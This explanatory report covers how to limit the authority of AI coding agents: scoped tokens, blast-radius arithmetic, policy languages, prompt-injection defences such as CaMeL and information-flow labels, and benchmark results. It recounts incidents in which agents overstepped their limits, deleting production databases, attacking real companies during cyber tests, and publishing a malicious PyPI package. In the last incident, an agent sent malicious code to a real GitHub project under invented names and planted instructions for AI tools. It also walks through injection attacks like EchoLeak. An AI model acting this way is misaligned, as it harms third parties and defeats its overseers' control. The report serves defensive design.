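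Amazon disputes this framing and attributes the outage to a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and denies the newspaper's report that a second event affected AWS. The two accounts largely agree about authority, though, because Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

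AI's role in later outages at Amazon is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company attributed that incident to an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread further than it should have.

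The best-documented case of 2026 involved PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. On 24 April, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took 9 seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

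The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Tom's Hardware, Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

The agent had found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that this one had access to the whole account.

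Railway's list contradicts Crane about environments and projects, but those three levels limit only where a token works, not what its holder can do there. Railway also offers access with more detailed permissions, but describes it as intended for third-party applications. A customer who wanted an ordinary token that could only change domains may therefore have had no good option.

The request that deleted the volume also had the structure that Hardy criticised. It named the volume, but the permission to delete it came separately, from a token that covered everything in the account. An agent holding only a capability to manage one domain could not have used it to delete a database, even if it had badly misunderstood its task.

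Two later cases have less public documentation. On 30 July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. The agent had unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

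Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved, which suggests that a firm should plan for mistakes as well as attacks. The count does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran with similar access and did no harm. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells products meant to prevent such damage.

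### Designing an agent's authority

The firm should first give its coding agent its own identity, preferably a separate one for each run. Saltzer and Schroeder call an entity that can receive permissions a principal, and describe it as the unit of accountability. If the agent uses an engineer's login, the release system will record the agent's actions under the engineer's name. If many programs share a credential, as OpenAI's research workloads did, investigators cannot easily tell them apart, and revoking the credential cuts off all of them. With a separate identity for each run, the firm can revoke Tuesday night's access without interrupting its other systems.

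An agent should get its permissions by delegation, in which the user passes on only the rights that the task requires. An agent that borrows the user's own rights can do anything the user can, as in the Kiro case. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of delegation that runs from the human user through the organisation operating the agent, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool that carries out the action. Authority should stay the same or shrink at each link. For example, an engineer who administers all the firm's services could give an agent the right to release code to just one service, and the agent could not give a sub-agent any broader right.

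Tools from different suppliers can respect delegation only if it has a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The June 2025 version of the protocol bases its authorisation rules on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password. Under these rules, a tool server must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass a client's token to another service. Both requirements are meant to prevent confused deputies.

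MCP's authorisation rules cover only part of the problem, because authorisation is optional and the rules do not determine how much access the server itself has. Surapani and colleagues cite research by Bühler and others, who found that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machines. Such a server could check every token correctly and still do far more damage than the token's owner could have done directly.

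Tokens should also be narrow and short-lived. Railway's own MCP server lets the user choose which workspaces and projects a token covers. Its tokens are short-lived, so there is no permanent token on the developer's disk for an agent to find. Expiry mainly protects against stolen or leftover credentials. If the harness renews the token automatically all night, the coding agent has the same authority as it would with a permanent token.

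The next step is to keep the token outside the sandbox and let a proxy attach it. The agent sends the proxy a request without a credential. The proxy checks the request against the permissions for that run, adds the real token, sends the request on and returns the answer without the token. However, the proxy is now a deputy too. If it attaches the token to any request addressed to the release system, the agent can no longer leak the token but can still delete everything the token covers. The proxy therefore has to check the operation and the target as well as the address.

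Reading and writing should use separate credentials. Most of the agent's work on a failing test is reading, and a read-only database account is enough for that. The agent can make changes through a few specific tools, such as one that releases a tested version to a named service. Separate credentials for test and production systems would also help. In the case Antipov reported, the agent confused test and production databases. If it had held only a test credential, the mistake would probably have produced an error message.

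An agent with read-only access to a database might still be able to write, because it could find a password that somebody stored there and use it to gain write access.

Finally, the firm should keep backups that none of the agent's credentials can alter. PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept copies at another site for disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes and their backups remain recoverable for 48 hours, as they already were when people deleted them through its website. This change would have reduced the PocketOS incident to a short outage if somebody had noticed within that time, but after a deletion on a Friday evening, the 48 hours would run out before staff returned on Monday.

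A provider's safeguards may not cover every kind of deletion either. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. The reply called the cases very different scenarios because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. A firm should rehearse restoring data to find out which deletions it can reverse, rather than rely on the provider's description of its backups.

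### Calculating the blast radius of the deployment token

A firm can estimate a token's blast radius by counting its permissions, each of which is one operation on one resource. Suppose the firm runs 12 services, each in a staging and a production environment, and its deployment token covers the whole account. The token's holder can release, roll back, reconfigure or delete any service, which makes 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 permissions. Eight of the services have a database in each environment that the holder can read, change or delete, which adds 8 × 2 × 3 = 48. The holder can also delete each database's backups, which adds 8 × 2 = 16 and brings the total to 160.

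A stolen or forgotten token is dangerous for as long as it works, so a rough measure of exposure is the number of permissions multiplied by the hours per day the token is valid. A permanent token for the whole account, with 160 permissions, has an exposure of 160 × 24 = 3,840 permission-hours a day.

| Deployment token | Permissions | Hours valid per day | Permission-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
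| Whole account, permanent | 160 | 24 | 3,840 |
| One service in production, all operations, permanent | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| One service in production, release and rollback only, permanent | 4 | 24 | 96 |
| The same, but issued for ten minutes for each of three releases | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The second token covers four operations on the service, three on its database and the deletion of its backups. The third appears to allow only two operations but in fact allows four, because code that the agent releases runs with the service's own access to its database, which lets the agent read and change that data indirectly. A firm that counted only the permissions listed on the token would miss this, just as it would miss a transitive path if it looked only at the sandbox's settings.

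Restricting the token to one service in production removes 95% of the permissions. Restricting the operations removes only four more permissions, but two of them, deleting the database and deleting its backups, could ruin the firm. A raw count gives each of these the same weight as a rollback, so it is sensible to record, beside the total, the worst thing the token permits and how long recovery would take.

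The last row also needs care, because a harmful change released with a token would stay in production until somebody noticed and removed it, even if the token lasted ten minutes instead of a day.

### Policy languages for tool calls

A token's permissions are usually fixed when somebody creates it, but an agent's needs can change during a task. Researchers have therefore developed policy languages for writing rules that determine which tool calls the harness will carry out. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thoroughly tested. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

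In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that compares sets of logical conditions, then checks whether each change would allow any calls that the old policy did not. Progent automatically applies changes that allow no new calls and requires explicit approval for the rest.

In the team's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task on the list is to send the user a summary of recent emails over Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack, which requires approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow messages only to that user. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the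 whole inbox to a stranger, any attempt to follow it fails because no rule allows the agent to send email.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate of such attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the team assumed a careless user who approved every expansion, so the improvement came from the policies the model wrote, not from the approval rule. When a human reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so reviewing them might not be much work, at least for short office tasks like those in the benchmark.

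*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because adversarial text in a tool's result could lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits. Progent's check on expansions answers the second criticism only if the approver is willing to refuse some expansions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken approvals remain a weakness. They also note that when a user installs Progent as a proxy, it does not cover the agent's built-in tools, a gap similar to the one in shell sandboxes.

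Rules that restrict a tool's arguments work best when the tool does one specific thing. A rule can easily limit a release tool to one service. Writing a rule for a shell is much harder because the argument can be an entire program, and the fragile command denylists that Rashidi described show how often people get this wrong. The firm's policy would be more reliable if the agent could release code only through a dedicated tool and its shell held no credentials.

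### Whether narrow permissions make agents less useful

Developers understandably grant broad permissions, because they cannot predict what a task will require and an unattended agent that stops for lack of a permission saves little work. The experiments suggest that narrowing permissions has a drawback, but that its size depends heavily on how precisely developers narrow them.

Shi and colleagues found that Progent kept task success close to that of an unprotected agent, with marginal reductions for some models. They compared it with a cruder defence in which a model picks the tools needed for the task and removes the others. That defence reduced task success more and let more attacks through, because it could only allow or block a whole tool. Progent also did worse on both measures when its policy was fixed at the start of a task than when the policy could be updated. An agent with a narrow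 policy and a way to request more permissions is therefore likely to be more useful than one whose limits never change.

*PRISM* (2026) tests whether an agent needs a tool by removing it and checking whether the agent can still finish its task. It cut the permissions in each role by 78.3% and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%, while agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. The 78.2% is the completion rate after the cut, so on its own it doesn't show how many tasks failed because of the cut. PRISM correctly predicted whether a tool was necessary in 88.7% of cases. In the other 11.3%, it could remove a tool the agent needs or keep one it doesn't.

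Agents also use authority they do not need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less powerful one would have been enough. Anyone who sets permissions from a log of past runs may therefore grant considerably more than the work requires, because the log records all the authority the agent used, including any it did not need.

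One remedy is to prompt or train agents to use less privilege. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests prompts that instruct agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same privilege level before moving up, along with training that teaches them to use greater privilege only as a last resort. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small open model on 1,500 tasks. On unseen tasks, its rate of safe success (completing the task without prohibited actions) rose from 64.36% to 98.48%.

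This is encouraging, but errors involving excess authority fell by only 3.77 percentage points, from 4.56% to 0.79%, so most of the improvement probably came from the model getting better at the tasks. Tu and Tu conclude that such training usefully supplements permission gates and sandboxes but does not replace them.

The firm could combine these findings in a fairly cheap trial. It could run the coding agent on old tickets in a copy of its systems, remove permissions one at a time, and restore only those the agent needs to make good repairs. Some new tickets would still need a permission that the old ones did not. For those, the agent could leave a finished patch and a request for the permission, and an engineer could decide in the morning.

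## Combined permissions: when separately safe tools are unsafe together

An agent can be dangerous even if each of its permissions is narrow. Suppose the firm's ticket reader fetched only employees' bug reports until the support team connected it to the customer support form. The support team might reasonably see little risk, since reading a ticket changes nothing. Another team had approved the release tool months earlier, when only colleagues could write to the agent. Neither decision looks careless on its own, but customers can now send text to an agent that can change the firm's live service.

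### Why an agent may obey the text it reads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent defense, because instructions and data share one prompt. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the model cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

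Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in those passages but does not prevent it. Training the model to ignore every instruction in a document would make it less useful, since a bug report, for example, may include the command that reproduces the fault.

### How well current defences work

Published defences often look stronger than they are, because researchers test them on a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, using attackers who could adapt to each one, and human attackers defeated all 12. According to Willison's summary in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports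 for most of them gave rates near zero.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test with a language model that rewrites an attack after learning only whether earlier versions worked. One filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks got past it. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked than when the user named the action. The coding agent's usual task is to fix whatever the ticket describes, which is close to the more vulnerable kind of instruction.

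Models also vary in how easily they can be hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

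Contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would probably succeed less often per attempt. But real attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

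Newer models are better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in content. In OpenAI's own tests, these instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust.

The best published result is for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks tool calls and other filters scan what the tools return. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, a testing company Anthropic hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded against the Claude models tested. Under Codex's comparable mode, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were aimed at an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to auto mode.

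Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode, as Willison (2026) reported. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the samples were small, with three or four successes in five runs depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the successes show that a score of zero did not mean immunity. A resistant model is useful, but a firm should still plan for an injection that works.

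### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short tests help developers decide which combinations of tools to avoid. Willison published the lethal trifecta in June 2025, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* built on it that October. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session, at least until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
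|---|---|---|
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | Can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could steal data | Can change state or communicate externally |
| If all three are present | Remove one | Remove one, start a new session with a fresh context, or supervise the agent |

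The trifecta and the Rule of Two differ mainly in the harm they cover. The trifecta covers only data theft, whereas the Rule of Two also covers an agent that deletes records or makes a payment on an attacker's instructions. Meta also allows all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions or some other reliable check validates them.

Both tests flag the coding agent once customers can write tickets. It reads untrusted text, can see the firm's private source code, and can release code to a live server, which could publish whatever the code contains. If the agent worked only on public code and public tickets, the trifecta would no longer apply because there would be no private data to steal. But a ticket could still induce the agent to release code that takes the service offline. The Rule of Two covers this risk because the live service is a sensitive system and a release changes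 its state.

Applying the tests would also show the firm that it had missed a source of untrusted text. Packages from the mirror come with documentation written by strangers, and the agent was reading that documentation before any customer wrote to it.

The firm could handle employees' and customers' tickets differently. For employees' tickets, it could install approved libraries in advance and let the agent release its own fixes, since the agent would then read nothing from strangers. For customers' tickets, the agent could work in a separate session with no release tool or network access, and leave a patch for an engineer. The two kinds of session must stay separate because the agent's notes on a customer's ticket could carry an injected instruction into the prompt of a session that can release code.

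Willison initially welcomed Meta's rule but later objected that its diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent with no access to anything private can still do harm, such as by posting abuse on a public forum. Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough and that the rule supplements least privilege. The PocketOS deletion, for example, involved no attacker, so neither test was designed to prevent it.

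### EchoLeak and similar weaknesses

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. An outsider could send the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could cause it to put private data into its answer in a form that sent the data outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything. Controls on content that linked to outside addresses failed to stop the leak. Microsoft fixed the weakness and said it knew of no affected customers.

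EchoLeak depended on the combination of reading email, searching documents and displaying links or images, all ordinary features of an office assistant. Willison describes a related weakness, reported in May 2026, in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening a message could pass data to an attacker even though it was sent only to the user.

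A 2025 case at Salesforce is closer to the ticket reader, because the malicious text arrived through a form for potential customers. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its interface could load images, but the list still included an expired domain, which researchers registered. The agent's safety therefore depended on someone maintaining a web setting that predated it.

Vendors have usually fixed such weaknesses by blocking the route by which data can leave, which tends to reduce usefulness less than removing private data or outside content. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out widely in June 2026, limits ChatGPT's outbound requests. It does not stop injected text from reaching the model, so an answer could still be wrong. OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it removes some functionality.

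### Planning before reading: CaMeL

Some designs enforce limits like these in ordinary software outside the model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026) clearly explains the mechanism, which would work as follows if an engineer asked the firm's agent to send Dana a summary of a customer's ticket.

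1. The planning model sees the engineer's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, has it summarised and sends the summary to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and stores the text in a variable that the planning model cannot see.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the ticket and writes the summary. It has no tools.
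4. The interpreter records where the summary came from. Before sending it, the interpreter checks a policy on whether data from that source may go to Dana.

If the ticket contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may write something odd in response. But the program has no step that sends the list, and nothing in the ticket can add one. The attacker can still make the summary misleading.

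This works well when the user's request determines the steps. It suits the coding agent's main job less well, because the files that need changing depend on what the ticket says. Even with a fixed plan, the model that writes the repair would still read the customer's words and might write harmful code.

CaMeL also does not automatically protect several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent delegated work to two others, each protected by CaMeL. An instruction planted in a database passed safely through two of the agents as data. The coordinating agent then included it in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter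 that keeps tool results out of the instructions.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, developed in the 1970s, is a more general approach. Every piece of data carries a label, anything derived from it inherits the label, and software checks the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies this approach to agents.

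A label on a piece of data can have two parts, the set of people allowed to read the data (R) and the data's trust level (t). When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)). Only people who may read both sources may read the result, and it gets the trust level of the less trusted source.

Suppose a customer's ticket is untrusted and readable by the customer, support staff and engineers, while the source code is trusted and readable only by engineers. A patch based on both is then untrusted and readable only by engineers.

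In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two policies that they consider enough for most practical cases. A "trusted action" policy permits a call only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it. A "permitted flow" policy lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under these policies, the agent could not release the patch on its own authority or send it to the customer, but it could still show the patch to an engineer.

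One drawback of labels is that they spread. Once the planning model reads one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES reduces this by hiding untrusted text in variables, as CaMeL does, but lets the planner open a variable, after which tighter restrictions apply. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, also tells the planner about the policies and lets it ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user vouches for a malicious email, the labels will no longer restrict what it can make the agent do.

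These designs also depend on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy, and on someone labeling the data correctly. *SPA* (2026) notes that systems with detailed policies for each tool, rather than one uniform rule, depend on every policy being correct and complete. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding labels on top of least privilege, but warns that strict labels can block legitimate work, such as following outside documentation.

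### What the protection costs

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings. Researchers plant the attacks in material the agent reads, then count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it achieves the attacker's goal.

The early designs stopped almost all attacks but completed fewer tasks, up to 30% fewer according to Kolluri and colleagues. Two other teams report larger reductions for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, the policy language described earlier, completed 59 and let 24 attacks through. *Kairos* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4.1. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, although they used the benchmark's standard tasks.

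Later work found that stronger models lose less performance under the restrictions. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their data channel reduced completion for those two models by less than one further point. However, they ran CaMeL without its optional data policies, so a firm that used those policies might see a larger drop in task completion.

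Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers required protected agents to finish without help but let unprotected ones take any action without approval. In practice, many firms require a person to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions. An ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. Labels could therefore make an agent more useful to a firm that would otherwise approve every release by hand. No attack succeeded in these tests, on the assumption that people reject every malicious action they review.

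A low attack rate can also result from a defence that blocks legitimate work, or from outdated attacks. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that removes tools the task does not seem to need. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack rate fell to 0.0%, but task completion fell to 25.0%, from 86.6% without a defence. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without added protection. They attribute this partly to the benchmark's old attacks, and note that adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model.

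### Reviewing the combination

These designs help only if someone notices that an agent needs one. Organisations often approve tools one at a time, and the approvals may come from different teams. Willison observes that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so no vendor can check the resulting combination. In the firm's case, even a rule requiring a security review for every new tool would have failed, because the support team only changed who could write to an existing source, without adding a tool or changing a permission.

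A combination review would look at everything one agent can use in a session. For the coding agent, it might begin with this record.

| Tool | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and project folder | No | Source code | None while the sandbox holds |
| Package mirror | Strangers' code and documentation | No | Requests can carry a little data out |
| Ticket reader | Customers' text | Customers' details | No |
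| Release tool | No | Live service | Changes the service and can publish data |

No tool has all three properties, so each would pass the Rule of Two by itself, but the agent as a whole fails. The review should record which property the firm will remove or restrict, what software enforces this, who made the decision, and what work the agent can no longer do. It should also list the changes that would require another review, including a new tool, a new group of people who can write to an existing source, and a new destination for the agent's output.

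A firm can assess every combination of an agent's tools by recording which of the three properties each tool has, because the properties of any set are those of its members combined. Reviewing each set separately would be impractical, since an agent with 20 tools has 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, possible sets. Removing tools cannot add a property, so if the full set of 20 passes, every smaller set passes too. Developers add tools constantly, but a new tool needs a fresh decision only if it adds a property that the agent lacked, or if the agent already has all three and relies on a restriction that the tool could bypass.

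Software can do much of this checking. Meta suggests that tools could declare their Rule of Two properties, so that a system can predict whether a call will succeed, fail or need approval. *APPA* (2026) presents a labelling system that works even when some tools are unlabelled, which would let a firm start with its riskiest tools. A cautious firm could assume that an unlabelled tool has all three properties until someone checks it.

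This makes the review manageable, but its quality depends on the labels. A reviewer could easily have recorded Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user as having no outside effect. Reviewers therefore have to trace each tool's output to where someone opens it, and to any other agent that might receive it as an instruction. Many useful agents will have all three properties. For those, the firm has the harder task of deciding which data may influence which actions.

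## Scope: telling an agent its limits and enforcing them

An agent's task also limits what it should do. The firm's coding agent may be able to release code to several services when tonight's ticket authorises changes to only one. Developers can state this scope in the prompt, enforce it in the environment, or do both. In several of the 2026 incidents, testers did neither, and the prompt misstated the agent's access.

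"You have no internet access" is a description, which can be true or false but forbids nothing. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, which applies whether or not a connection exists but works only if the model obeys it. A firewall that refuses every outgoing connection is an enforced block, which works regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

A true description of the sandbox's network access can save time by keeping the agent from trying connections that will fail. A false one can mislead both the developer and the agent. The developer may believe that the prompt rules out internet use when it doesn't. The agent may rely on the description to work out where it is. Suppose the firm's prompt says that the sandbox can reach only the firm's own test servers, but a mistake leaves the sandbox open to the internet. If the agent then comes across a customer's live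 server, it has more reason to think the server belongs to the firm than it would have had without the description.

An instruction to touch only the servers named in the ticket would have covered this case, because it applies whether or not the sandbox works. It therefore makes sense to enforce a block, add an instruction in case the block fails, and describe the sandbox to the agent only after somebody has checked that the description is accurate.

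### Anthropic's four incidents

Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for several AI developers, made all the tests in which Anthropic found Claude models attacking real organisations. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. No prompt specified which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search for the flag.

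In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check invented names against real companies, but missed a little-known domain that matched the fictional company's name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the user's name. It then searched more widely, found the real company's website and assumed that the site was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four runs attacked the real company, and Anthropic reports that they obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.

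Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, was attacking a fictional company whose setup instructions told employees to install a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the company's machines to install it. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

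The model spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour of publication, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to scan them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

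An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it reached the internet, tested whether it was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook its target's network neighbours for other contestants' exercises, and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

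The fourth incident, the January case that Anthropic disclosed in September, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It determined that the task had become impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to do so failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness.

The model tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it kept searching, found a third party's machine and mistook it for part of the exercise. It used a password stored there to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget.

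In three of these incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it failed to reach or break into its assigned target. The models had nobody to ask for help, whereas a human contestant could have asked the organisers. Only one of the models tried to stop, and it was unable to.

The PyPI case differs because Anthropic thinks publishing the package may have been the exercise's intended solution. If so, a general warning to behave responsibly might not have been enough. The prompt needed to list the public PyPI as out of scope.

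### The same tests at other developers

Irregular had run tests from the same set for other developers. In August 2026, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that Irregular described this as the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed and said it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about its containment and how it authorises weaker guardrails during tests.

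OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to reporting that Willison quotes, the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model did no harm and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the intrusions since July but did not think they warranted disclosure, so it did not disclose them until a newspaper asked.

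Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, which is consistent with Irregular's figure. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a pilot of 1,000 runs would have less than a 10% chance of including an incident. Testers watching models in a pilot would therefore probably have missed the open connection, whereas a connection test would have revealed it immediately.

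### AISI's incident: open access on purpose

AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran 122 attempts at a challenge on two simulated networks, using seven models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of these runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

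The most serious run lasted more than 34 hours. AISI's technical report describes how an agent running Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it mistakenly connected with the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code to the project. To get the change approved, it emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project's pages.

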